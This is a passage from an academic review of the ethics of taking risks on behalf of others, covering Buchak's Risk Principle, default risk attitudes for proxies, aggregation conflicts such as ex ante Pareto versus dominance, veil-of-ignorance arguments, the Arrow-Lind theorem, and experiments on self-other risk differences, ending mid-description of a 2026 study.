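We can picture the patient's prospects as ten equally likely futures, with one possible self in each. Under treatment 2, nine selves lose nothing and one loses 18 years. Under treatment 1, all ten lose 2 years. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 therefore takes 2 years from each of nine selves, or 18 in total, and saves the unlucky self 16. A proxy who counts every self's years equally chooses treatment 2, but one who gives the unlucky self's claim more than 18/16, or 1.125, times the weight of each of the others chooses treatment 1.

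This could explain why the carpool driver may cause delay without permission but not danger. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and a self who dies in a crash is much worse off than one who arrives late. But the comparison with separate people is imperfect. Someone who suffers so that nine others can benefit may get nothing in return, whereas the patient's unlucky self had the same 90% chance of a good result as the other nine, and only one of the ten will ever exist.

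Thoma objects more directly that the ten possible selves are still there when the proxy knows that the patient is risk-neutral. If fairness to the unluckiest of them requires caution, it seems to require it here too, so the proxy should overrule her and choose treatment 1. Yet under the Risk Principle, he should use her own attitude. Buchak needs to explain why learning a person's attitude removes the claims of her unlucky self.

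One possible reason appears in Buchak's 2017 paper. If the gamble was worth it to the patient, the proxy can tell her so however it turns out, and Buchak thinks this replaces the usual justification. This works well if the patient has agreed to the gamble, because people can give up their own claims, but less well if the proxy merely knows her character. A brother who is certain that his sister would gamble still hasn't heard her accept the risk. Buchak left open whether knowledge or consent matters, and the answer affects how far the argument from possible selves can support both halves of her principle.

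In the abstract for her July 2026 Jack Smart Lecture at the Australian National University, Buchak writes that the principle lacks justification and calls the asymmetry puzzling. She then argues that a link between risky choices for one person and the distribution of benefits among several people can justify the principle and explain the asymmetry. In a conference talk earlier that month (Buchak 2026), she used the same link to propose a single schema for known and unknown risk attitudes. A single schema is the right kind of reply to Thoma, who objected that the argument for caution had no natural stopping point. But Buchak still has to explain why a known attitude should change how much the unlucky self counts.

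Buchak presents the ethics of risk and the ethics of distribution as supporting each other. This link is also a weakness, because someone who gives no priority to the worse off has little reason to accept either. Thoma makes a similar point about Buchak's veil-of-ignorance argument for such priority, in which people choose without knowing who they will be. That argument uses the Risk Principle as a premise, so basing the principle on priority for worse-off selves would be circular.

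### When the principal is badly off

The asymmetry looks weakest when the safe option is bad. Suppose a person needs 50 units of income for a minimally decent life, and a proxy can get her either a sure 40 or an even chance of 100 or 0. The sure option leaves her short. Lisa Hecht, whose argument Thoma describes, holds that a proxy who doesn't know the person's risk attitude may gamble for her if this gives her a chance at the minimally decent life she is entitled to. Hecht builds on Madeleine Hayenhjelm's work on people who take risks from a position of vulnerability.

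Julian Jonker draws the opposite conclusion. He writes about development policy, where the people affected are often very poor. He thinks their vulnerability gives decision-makers especially strong reasons to be cautious when they don't know people's risk attitudes. A family can carry on if it gets 40 but may go hungry if it gets 0.

Some of this disagreement may be about values. If reaching 50 matters a great deal to the person, the utilities should include that, as they should for Buchak's Alice, who needed exactly $50 for a bus ticket. Even a risk-neutral proxy might then choose the gamble. If falling to 0 means starvation, the utilities should include that too, and the same proxy might choose the sure 40. Hecht and Jonker disagree about risk attitudes only if they would still disagree after the proxy has counted these effects. Hecht's remaining claim would be that a person's entitlement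 to a decent life permits the proxy to gamble for it. This would contradict Buchak, whose principle forbids the gamble whenever a reasonable person could refuse it as too risky, but it would still permit the proxy to choose the sure 40.

### Other defaults

A proxy could instead be risk-neutral until she learns her principal's risk attitude. Risk neutrality produces the best average result, and Zhao's argument from long series of decisions gives some support to using it for each decision. It also seems impartial, since it favors neither caution nor daring. But most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, according to the research that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, so a risk-neutral proxy will usually take more risk than her principal would.

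A proxy could use the typical risk attitude of people similar to the principal in age, sex, nationality or class. If the result disappointed him, she could say that she took the risk she had reason to think he would want. Buchak isn't sure whether this is justified, but she thinks the Risk Principle can allow for it. If facts about a group are good evidence of what the principal prefers, the proxy partly knows his preferences. If they aren't, she should stay with the cautious default. She can also take more risks for a friend than for a stranger, because she knows more about the friend.

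Buchak was stricter in 2017. She argued that most people's willingness to take a certain risk isn't reason enough to take it for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse. She contrasted this with buying ice cream for a stranger, where knowing that most people like chocolate is reason enough to buy it, even if many prefer vanilla. Her later position depends more on the evidence about the principal, but the Risk Principle doesn't specify how good that evidence has to be. If 70% of similar people would accept a gamble, the proxy has fairly good evidence about the principal and still has a 30% chance of being wrong.

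Group averages have other problems. The principal belongs to many groups, and a young woman's age might suggest one attitude and her nationality another. It may also be wrong for a proxy to copy the typical attitude. Economists commonly assume that people give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. A proxy who did the same would be cautious about rare disasters but would also tend to like lottery tickets.

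Any default will sometimes be wrong, so another approach is to compare how bad the different errors would be. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two tuberculosis tests. Kit A wrongly reports the disease in 1% of healthy people and misses it in 10% of those who have it. Kit B wrongly reports it in 10% of healthy people and misses it in 1% of those who have it. If it is worse to leave a sick person untreated than to treat a healthy one, kit B is the better choice. Similarly, a default can be too cautious for some principals and too daring for others. The proxy should consider how bad and how likely each mismatch is, and choose the default with the least expected mismatch.

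### Three possible principals

These defaults can recommend different options in the earlier choice between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0. In this version, there is no threshold for a decent life, and the principal values every unit equally. The proxy knows that the principal has one of three equally likely risk attitudes, which give him a certainty equivalent for the gamble of 50, 42 or 30. The table shows how much the principal loses, by his own ranking, if the proxy chooses the option the principal likes less.

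| Possible principal | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Loss if the proxy takes the sure 40 | Loss if the proxy takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly cautious | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **40.67** | **4** | **3.33** |

A risk-neutral proxy takes the gamble, which she values at 50. A proxy who uses the typical attitude also takes it, whether "typical" means the middle certainty equivalent of 42 or the average of 40.67. So does a proxy who minimizes expected mismatch, which is 3.33 for the gamble and 4 for the sure 40. Only a proxy who follows the Risk Principle takes the sure 40, because the very cautious principal would want it and his attitude is well within Buchak's limit.

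The rival defaults sometimes conflict. If the sure amount were 41, taking it would mean a loss of 9, 1 or 0, depending on the principal, for an average of 3.33. The average loss from the gamble would rise to 3.67. Taking the sure amount would then minimize expected mismatch, even though two of the three possible principals would still prefer the gamble.

With the original sure amount of 40, even a proxy who worries mainly about serious mismatches should gamble. From largest to smallest, the possible losses are 10, 2 and 0 if she takes the sure amount and 10, 0 and 0 if she gambles, so the worst loss is the same but the next one is smaller with the gamble. To prefer the sure 40, she has to count each unit of loss from wrongly exposing the very cautious principal to risk as more than 1.2 times as bad as a unit of loss from wrongly denying the others their gamble, because the cautious principal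 would lose 10 units and the others would lose 12 in total.

That is a low threshold for anyone who finds the carpool case convincing. But the extra weight needs its own justification. The very cautious principal's loss of 10 already reflects how much he minds the chance of getting nothing, so using his caution to justify the extra weight would count it twice. A better reason would be that imposing a risk on someone without his agreement is wrong in itself, however much he loses by his own ranking.

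Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise for choices that affect a group, which Mogensen discusses. He averages the members' risk functions but gives more weight to the more cautious members. A proxy could treat her three possible principals in the same way. If she splits the remaining weight equally between the other two, she takes the sure 40 once the very cautious principal has more than 37.5% of the total, compared with the 33.3% he has under equal weights. By the same calculation, she should take the sure 40 if she thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that her principal is the very cautious one. A small error in estimating how common such people are would be enough to reverse the choice.

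Extra weight on the error of wrongly exposing a principal to risk favors the sure 40, but no amount of it could justify taking a sure 17, because all three possible principals would rather gamble. Someone at Buchak's limit would still take the 17, because he values the gamble at only 16.67, and a proxy who knows nothing about her principal would have to take it too. If she knows that he is one of these three, the natural way to extend the Risk Principle is to use the most cautious attitude consistent with her evidence, which here means a certainty equivalent of 30. So even a little information about the range of attitudes can greatly reduce what a proxy gives up by defaulting to caution.

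All of these calculations assume that losing ten units is as bad for the risk-neutral principal as for the very cautious one. We can't infer this from their choices, which only show how each person ranks their own options. If cautious people are often cautious because they are poor, ten units may matter more to them. That would be a reason to choose the sure 40 even without any special objection to imposing risk.

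The calculations also assume that a principal loses something when the proxy uses a risk attitude different from his own. This conflicts with Nebel and Buchak's proposal that when reasonable attitudes disagree, as they do here, there is no fact about which option is better for him. If the proposal is right, the numbers in the table measure how far each choice departs from what he would have wanted, but not how much it harms him. A proxy who accepts the proposal can use them only if she thinks that going against his wishes is itself a reason against a choice, and that this reason gets stronger the further the choice departs from what he would have wanted.

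## What changes when one choice affects many people?

A proxy with one principal has one risk attitude to follow, override or guess at. A health minister who chooses a vaccine for a whole country has millions of principals, some more cautious than others, and must make one choice for all of them. Even if they all prefer the same vaccine, there can be a case for choosing a different one.

The ex ante Pareto principle is a reason against doing so. Under this principle, if everyone affected prefers one risky option to another before anyone knows the result, the chooser should prefer it too. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma finds it highly plausible that anyone who defers to individual principals must also accept this principle for groups. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) limits it to people who share the same evidence and probabilities, know what is good for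 them and have reasonable attitudes to risk. Otherwise, people might agree only because they are all mistaken. Cibinel thinks the principle is very hard to resist within these limits.

### Ann and Bob

Suppose an official must choose between two options for Ann and Bob. Each unit in the table is equally good for whoever gets it, and a single coin flip determines what both people get. Ann finds an even chance of 10 or 0 as good as a certain 3. Bob, who is less cautious, finds the same gamble as good as a certain 4.5.

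| | Heads | Tails | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | Ann 3.5, Bob 10 | Ann 3.5, Bob 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Option Y | Ann 10, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 4 | 3 | 4 |

Both of them prefer X, so by ex ante Pareto the official should choose it. But if the coin lands heads, Y leaves one person with 10 and the other with 4, while X leaves them with 10 and 3.5. If it lands tails, Y leaves them with 4 and 0, and X with 3.5 and 0. Provided it doesn't matter who gets which amount, Y is better either way. Choosing X would therefore violate a second principle, statewise dominance, which forbids choosing an option when another is sure to turn out better.

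X moves the gamble from Ann to Bob, who minds it less, but their combined total is half a unit lower than under Y whichever way the coin lands. If the units were money, the official could avoid the problem by choosing Y and letting the two of them trade. Ann would swap her gamble for Bob's certain 4, and both would prefer the result to Y. Ann would also be happier than under X, and Bob would be no worse off than under X. The dilemma is serious only when people can't trade what they get, as with the effects of a vaccine.

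Whether X wastes anything depends on whether a risk attitude is a means or an end, a question raised in the discussion of deference. If Ann's caution is only a means to getting more units, the official who chooses Y produces more of what Ann and Bob care about, and the table leaves out nothing else that matters to them. But suppose each of them dislikes facing the gamble for its own sake. The gamble averages 5 units, so we could subtract 2 units when Ann faces it and 0.5 when Bob does. X then totals 13 units to Y's 12 on heads and 3 to Y's 2 on tails, so the two principles no longer conflict.

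### Which principle should give way?

Economists distinguish an ex ante approach, which starts from what people prefer before the uncertainty is resolved, from an ex post approach, which starts from the possible results. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), one can accept both approaches when the probabilities are given, but not when people rely on their own estimates. Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair, so it should be possible to accept both approaches in their case.

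The official can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, but the rule this requires has a drawback. Cibinel explains that, if individuals maximize expected utility, a strengthened version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the official must add up the utilities that represent each person's choices between gambles. If Ann and Bob each have a utility of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting 10, the gamble has a utility of 0.5 for each. Ann's certain 3.5 must then have a utility above 0.5, because she prefers it to the gamble, and Bob's certain 4 must have a utility below 0.5. X now has the higher total utility on both heads and tails. But the official is treating 3.5 units for Ann as more important than 4 for Bob, and would do so even if nobody faced any risk. It is hard to see why a cautious person should get priority when the outcomes are certain.

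Cibinel proves a more general version of this problem and attributes it to welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters when we evaluate results. He compares a guaranteed 5 units of welfare for each of two people with a coin flip that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Ex ante Pareto favors the coin flip if both people are risk-seeking and the guaranteed 5 if both are cautious. The possible distributions of welfare are the same whichever attitude they have, so something other than welfare must affect which result is better. Theories that allow for this either fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) presents a similar conflict in measuring how well off a single individual is.

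Philosophers who have studied these conflicts disagree about what to give up. Simon Blessenohl presents a dilemma between going against everyone's preference and accepting a surely worse result. Cibinel's earlier article, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), offers a way out based on the complaints that individuals could make. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Fiat, whose result Thoma describes, argue that proxies should at least sometimes use a single risk attitude, either neutral or cautious, for everyone.

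Their version of dominance has a stricter condition than the one above. It forbids choosing an option when another is certain to produce both a higher total and a more equal distribution. Y doesn't meet that condition, because on tails the gap between Ann and Bob is 4 under Y and 3.5 under X. Y would meet it if Ann got 0.6 instead of nothing on tails. If she weights a 50% chance at 0.3, as her original valuation implies, she would value that gamble at 0.6 + 0.3 × 9.4 = 3.42 and still prefer her certain 3.5. Bob would still prefer X too, so both would favor an option with a lower total and more inequality however the coin lands. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine their argument.

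Giving everyone the same attitude doesn't always prevent the conflict either. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that it can still arise if their theory of choice permits the Allais preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob face the four lotteries from the first section, and both prefer L4 to L3 and L1 to L2. One policy gives Ann L4 and Bob L1, while another gives Ann L3 and Bob L2. Under each policy, the same ticket decides the result for both people.

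| Ticket | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $0, Bob $1m |
| 2–11 | Ann $1m, Bob $5m | Ann $5m, Bob $1m |
| 12–100 | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $1m, Bob $0 |

Both people prefer the first policy, yet for every ticket the two policies pay the same two amounts. Adding a few dollars to every prize under the second policy would make it certain to turn out better, and both people would still prefer the first. A proxy could avoid this conflict by representing everyone's caution with one shared curved utility function and adding up the results, but she would then be using expected utility theory. Anyone who uses Buchak's theory for individuals has to give up one of the principles or accept that it can matter who gets which amount.

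### Behind the veil of ignorance

Buchak uses caution about risk to argue for a particular way of dividing benefits among people. Her argument relies on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize expected utility, which would lead them to choose the principles with the highest average welfare. John Rawls, who named the veil, assumed they would have no probabilities to use and argued that they would give absolute priority to the worst off.

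Buchak takes a position between the two. She keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but uses risk-weighted expected utility. People behind the veil don't know what their own risk attitudes will turn out to be, so by the Risk Principle they should adopt the most cautious attitude within reason. The formula for one person's gamble then becomes a formula for a whole society, with shares of the population in place of probabilities. If u₁ is the welfare of the worst-off of n people and uₙ that of the best-off, the value of the distribution is:

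W = u₁ + r((n − 1)/n)[u₂ − u₁] + … + r(1/n)[uₙ − uₙ₋₁]

In a society of two people, the risk function r(p) = p² gives the worse-off person a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person a weight of 1/4. If both have 2 units, the value is 2, but if one has 4 and the other has nothing, the value is 1. A unit for the worse-off person counts as much as three for the better-off person, as long as the same person remains worse off. At Buchak's rough limit of what is reasonable, it would count as much as five. Unlike Rawls, she always gives the better-off some weight, so a large enough benefit to them can outweigh a small one to the worse-off.

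The formula works for distributions that are certain, but most policies have uncertain effects. Nebel considers three ways to extend it to these policies. The proxy could calculate the value of each possible distribution and then evaluate the gamble over those values. She could instead calculate what the gamble is worth to each person and then combine those amounts. Or she could imagine being behind the veil, with an equal chance of being each person in each state of the world, and evaluate the policy as a single gamble. The table shows the results of all three methods for Nebel's policies for Cat and Dan, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Each pair of numbers gives Cat's welfare first.

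| Policy | Heads | Tails | Worth to Cat, Dan | Results first | People first | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

A proxy who starts with the results ranks C above D, although Cat and Dan both prefer D. If she starts with the people, she ranks E above D, although D has the better distribution whether the coin lands heads or tails. The one-step method treats her uncertainty about who she is in the same way as her uncertainty about the coin, and Nebel argues that the veil actually supports this method. It avoids both mistakes but makes two others. It ranks F above E, although both people prefer E, and it ranks F above C, although C has the better distribution on both heads and tails by Buchak's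 formula.

Nebel concludes that this undermines Buchak's argument for giving the worse-off extra weight. Someone could still defend that weighting on other grounds and accept one of the violations. An egalitarian, for instance, might go against everyone's preferences because she thinks inequality is bad in itself. Buchak can't easily say this, because she holds that only individuals' interests matter and wants to be able to justify the choice to each of them.

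Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, attacks the assumption of equal chances. To calculate the risk of ending up poor, people behind the veil must know how many would be poor under each principle they might choose. That number depends on which jobs people would take at which wages, how much they envy their neighbors, the state of technology and much else. Weithman doubts that anyone could know enough to make the calculation. Buchak has replied that if the information were available, there would be no reason to withhold it, because knowing the size of the social classes doesn't help anyone favor her own. Weithman agrees that it wouldn't bias them, but holds that the basic principles of justice should apply to people simply as moral persons and shouldn't depend on the accidents of one society's economy.

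This objection is narrower than Nebel's. Weithman addresses Rawls's question about the basic institutions of a society and accepts that Buchak's formula may suit other questions. For example, a hospital that knows how many patients each of two treatments would help already has the figures it needs to apply it.

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Buchak's premise about caution and extends it to unknown probabilities. Many people would pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, even though they have no more reason to expect heads than tails from either coin. Stefánsson argues that this preference is a kind of risk aversion, because the average chance of heads is 50% for both coins, but the second coin's actual chance is more spread out, at either 0 or 100%. If proxies must use the most cautious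 reasonable attitude, people behind the veil should also be cautious about unknown probabilities.

The result is a different theory of distribution. In Buchak's theory, a person's rank determines how much weight her welfare gets. In Stefánsson's, equality itself matters, because one person's excellent life can have more moral value when everyone else's life is excellent than when half the population is much worse off. Buchak denies that her own view values equality in this way, even though her premise about caution helps to produce Stefánsson's result. Stefánsson points out that one could also conclude that the veil of ignorance is too sensitive to small changes in its assumptions to settle which distribution is fair.

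### People who don't exist yet

We can't ask people who haven't been born how much risk they would accept, so Buchak argues in her 2019 article on climate change that we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect large numbers of future people. Her recommendations for climate policy come close to those usually associated with the precautionary principle, and she would spend more on preventing a catastrophe than its expected cost alone would justify.

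Richard Pettigrew applies similar reasoning to human extinction and reaches the disturbing result that a cautious total utilitarian could prefer extinction to survival. Total utilitarians want to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, and many think preventing extinction is extremely important because the future could contain so many good lives. But it could also contain enormous suffering. In an invented example, the future has a 75% chance of being worth 100 and a 25% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival is worth 50 on average, but with the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit, it is worth −100 + 0.487 × 200, or about −2.6, which is less than the 0 for extinction.

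Pettigrew doesn't recommend this, but takes it as a reason to doubt that we should set priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever they imply. The example depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of a terrible future were 20%, survival would be worth about 14 under the same risk function.

Mogensen argues that respect for other people's risk attitudes can't support either conclusion. One problem is that Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible result before applying a risk attitude, which he gets by combining theirs. Suppose two people each have 5 units, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. With the risk function r(p) = p², each of them values the coin flip at only 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the total would rise from 10 to 11 for certain, so Pettigrew's method requires the coin flip.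 Pettigrew replies that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare has to accept this. Mogensen objects that a rule that overrides both people's preferences can't be based on respect for their risk attitudes.

A proxy who wants to respect the risk attitudes of the people affected should start with what each gamble is worth to each person. That works only if the same people will exist whatever the proxy does. A climate or energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. On Mogensen's view, someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so a gamble in which a person might not exist has no definite value for that person.

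One response is to count only people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out almost everyone in the distant future. Another is to group the outcomes in which the same people exist, calculate what the gamble is worth to those people within each group, and then apply the risk function to the totals. Mogensen tests this method on a case with three equally likely outcomes.

| | First result | Second result | Third result |
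|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist |

The method values this gamble at 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba would also exist in the third result, with a life worth living at a welfare of 1. Nobody else is affected, but the value falls to 4.55. The method therefore counts an extra good life as a large loss, which can't be right. This happens because the second and third results now contain the same three people, so the method treats these results as one group and discounts each person's welfare for risk before adding it up. Previously it used their actual welfare in each result.

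Mogensen claims only that no known method works, so somebody may still find one. Other reasons for caution about the climate remain, including the interests of children who are already alive. Starting with individuals also has an odd consequence in the opposite direction. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a case where climate change is sure to harm society overall, but each person could gain or lose depending on how it unfolds. If nobody's prospects get worse on average, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, even though she knows she will call the result catastrophic whichever way it turns out.

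### Public money and public risks

Governments rarely ask citizens about their risk attitudes before building a road, and they might not need to. In their 1970 article *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that when a government spreads a project's risk over enough taxpayers, each person's share becomes so small that even cautious people have almost no reason to worry about it.

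Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $100 million, for an average gain of $100 million. Under expected utility theory, the amount that each of n taxpayers would give up to avoid the uncertainty in her share is roughly:

premium per person ≈ ½ × a × σ² / n²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the project's return, $200 million, and a measures how sharply the person's utility function curves. Multiplying by n gives the premium for the whole population, ½ × a × σ² / n, which shrinks as the population grows. If a is 0.0001 per dollar, a million taxpayers would give up about $2 each, or $2 million in total, while ten million would give up about two cents each, or $200,000 in total. The government can then judge the project by its average return alone.

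This is quite different from imposing risk neutrality on people. Arrow and Lind start from taxpayers' own caution and show that it hardly affects what they would want the government to do. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with deference, but only under certain conditions:

- The project's return must be independent of people's other income. A toll road earns most when the economy is doing well and least when taxpayers are already struggling, so each share adds to a risk they already face. The total cost of that extra risk doesn't disappear as the population grows.
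- The government must actually spread the gains and losses. If a dam fails, the people who live below it bear most of the harm, however many taxpayers helped to pay for it.
- The risk must get smaller when more people share it. A million people can divide a financial loss, but they can't divide polluted air, which each of them breathes in full.

The argument also depends on expected utility theory. If each of a million taxpayers has the risk function r(p) = p² and no other uncertain income, she values an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $100 at −100 + 0.25 × 400 = $0, although the average gain is $100. With ten million taxpayers, each share is a tenth as large and still worth $0 to her. Most people's other income is uncertain, however, and a small independent risk then has much less effect on how their possible results rank against each other. This brings even taxpayers with this risk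 function close to Arrow and Lind's conclusion. The same reasoning might apply to an AI system that makes many small choices, if the choices are independent and different people bear the results.

For risks that don't meet these conditions, governments usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total value of a policy's benefits with its costs. Thoma explains that analysts can make this comparison in two ways. They can measure people's preferences between the risky prospects a policy would give them, which captures their risk attitudes. Or they can take the average value of the possible outcomes, as health economists do with QALYs and other analysts do with surveys of life satisfaction. This second method treats everyone as risk-neutral.

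The first method is common for dangers to life. Suppose a factory exposes 100,000 residents to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and on average they would pay $900 each to remove it. The benefit of removing the danger is $90 million, or $9 million for each of the ten deaths the regulator expects to prevent. The $900 reflects how residents feel about the risk and how much they value their lives. But it also reflects their income, so a poor resident can look more willing to take risks than she is. Regulators commonly apply one average figure to everyone, so the most cautious residents get less protection than they would choose and the least cautious get more.

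Scharding, whose 2021 proposal Thoma describes, thinks honoring every individual's risk attitude would be unworkable. On her view, a public risk is justifiable if it is acceptable to someone with the average attitude in the population. This is more practical than Buchak's default, under which one reasonable objector could rule out a risk. But it protects a cautious minority less, since a regulator could impose a danger that many of those exposed would reasonably refuse.

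Averaging people's risk attitudes can also lead to a choice that everyone opposes. Someone with an attitude halfway between Ann's and Bob's would value the gamble at 3.75. An official who used this figure for both of them would value X at 7.25 and Y at 7.75, and would choose Y although both prefer X. Hayashi (2020) proves a more general result in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* Suppose society must become more cautious when its members do, and must follow their preferences whenever they all agree. If people's preferences among outcomes that involve no risk stay the same, the only way to meet both requirements is to always copy the same individual's risk attitude.

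An official who seeks a compromise may also give too much weight to people like herself. In *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, Ballyk (2025) reports experiments on choices that affected two people. Over a third of decision-makers were willing to accommodate the other person's risk preferences. They accommodated a wide range but tended to favor preferences close to their own. A published average would at least be harder for an official to skew toward her own preferences.

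Official guidance in the United States leans toward risk neutrality. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget, sets out how federal agencies should analyze regulations. In January 2025, an executive order directed the office to reinstate the 2003 version, under which analysts should generally assume that society is risk-neutral and justify any other assumption. In Britain, the Treasury has long asked appraisers, in its Green Book, to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays. Correcting the estimates can make a project look less attractive, but it doesn't add caution about risk.

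A regulator who follows the American rule can still take account of people's caution if she values safety by what residents would pay for it, because that amount reflects how they feel about their own danger. She is then risk-neutral only about uncertainty in the total benefits. That is reasonable for one of many small, unrelated regulations, because the errors tend to cancel out. Arrow and Lind's argument gives her much less reason to be risk-neutral about a pandemic or a financial crisis, which would hit most people at the same time and also reduce their other income.

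## Do people take more or less risk for others than for themselves?

Philosophers who propose rules for proxies often appeal to ordinary practice. Buchak, for instance, treats excessive risk as worse than excessive caution partly because she thinks this fits how people decide for others. Psychologists and economists have studied how people make these decisions, mostly by offering them the same gambles once for themselves and once for someone else.

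### The standard experiment

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 110 people at the University of Nottingham in pairs of friends. Each participant chose between a sure sum of £5 to £95 and a 5% to 95% chance of winning £100. They made the same 77 choices for themselves, for their friend and for a participant they didn't know. One choice of each kind counted toward a real payment, which averaged £3. The sum at which someone switches from the sure sum to the gamble gives their certainty equivalent.

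Most participants were risk-averse for themselves and about equally so for their friends, but their choices for the stranger were closer to the gamble's average value. Ten of the 99 people in the final analysis were risk-seeking for themselves, and they took fewer risks for the stranger. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the pattern fits the "risk-as-feelings" hypothesis that attitudes to risk come largely from emotional reactions. These reactions are weaker when someone else bears the result, so both risk-averse and risk-seeking people should be closer to risk-neutral when they choose for others.

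Social values theory predicts instead that people choose for others whatever their society approves of. They would be more cautious for a friend than for themselves about physical safety, where people admire prudence, and more daring about asking someone out, where people admire boldness.

### What the averages hide

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They measured the difference between choices for others and choices for oneself in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more risk for others. The overall average was almost exactly zero, but the averages for different kinds of choice were further from zero.

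| Type of choice | Effects averaged | Average difference | Risk taken for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 49 | 0.01 | Same |
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 | More |
| Health | 11 | −0.30 | Less |
| Money, all studies | 31 | 0.04 | Same |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.16 | Slightly more (not quite significant) |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.26 | Less |

If choices follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.57 means that the average person choosing for someone else takes more risk than about 72% of people choosing for themselves.

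The results for money fit the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to gamble when they face a sure loss, and both tendencies seem weaker when they choose for others. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in choices for strangers. The results for health and relationships fit social values theory better. But every relationship study used or adapted one earlier set of scenarios, so the largest effect in the table may depend on a few stories about dating and friendship. The money studies are also limited, because nearly all of them involved small sums.

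Batteux and colleagues' averages don't support their further conclusion that people take less medical risk for someone close to them than for a stranger. The average difference between choices for oneself and for others was −0.26 for close relations and −0.32 for strangers. Only the first was statistically significant, because it came from eleven effects and the second came from four.

Other meta-analyses produce different averages. Pavel Atanasov combined 18 studies and found that people were more cautious for others by 0.15 standard deviations, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). The difference was 0.33 in choices with possible losses and not significant when people could only gain. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) reviews a larger literature, which includes shifts toward risk, shifts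 toward caution and no shift at all. The average difference was only 0.10, but it was between 0.66 and 0.78 in the opposite direction in some studies with high-stakes hypothetical scenarios. An overall average therefore depends heavily on which kinds of choice researchers have studied most.

It is also of little use for predicting what any one person will do. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, about a third of participants took more risk with another person's money than with their own, and about a third took less. But only 3% consistently did one or the other across three tasks. About 7% would have been that consistent if everyone had picked "more", "less" or "the same" at random each time. Most participants evidently had no stable tendency to take more or less risk for others.

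The way people learn the odds can matter too. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that participants chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they learned about the gambles from experience. The difference disappeared when the researchers also described the gambles.

Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, found no consistent difference between choices for oneself and for others, even among professionals who choose for others every day. The four preregistered experiments involved 1,337 people in Norway. Financial advisers considered a pension investment for themselves or a client. Leaders in local government and at a hospital considered layoffs that threatened their own job or a colleague's, and a general sample of employees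 and leaders considered a salary negotiation. All four groups took more risk when the same problem mentioned losses instead of gains, so the wording affected them more than who bore the risk. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 0.25 to 0.39, but could easily have missed one of 0.10.

The hospital leaders in Norway decided about jobs, not treatments, so these results are consistent with French doctors' reports that they were less willing to take risks with patients' health than with their own.

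### When choosing for someone else costs money

In the usual experiment, a participant gives up nothing when she chooses for another person. Someone who doesn't care what a stranger receives has no reason to think about the choice, and the researcher can't distinguish her answers from those of someone who does care. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) made participants weigh the other person's payment against their own.

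They recruited 300 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and analysed the 267 who seemed to pay attention. Each completed 20 price lists, which are series of choices between two options that gradually change in value. One in five received a bonus based on one of their choices. The comparison has three steps:

1. The participant reveals which sure sum she finds as good as a gamble for herself. Suppose she finds $9 as good as a 50% chance of $18.50.
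2. The researchers double the sure sum and offer it to a stranger. The participant reveals how much money for herself she finds as good as the stranger's $18.
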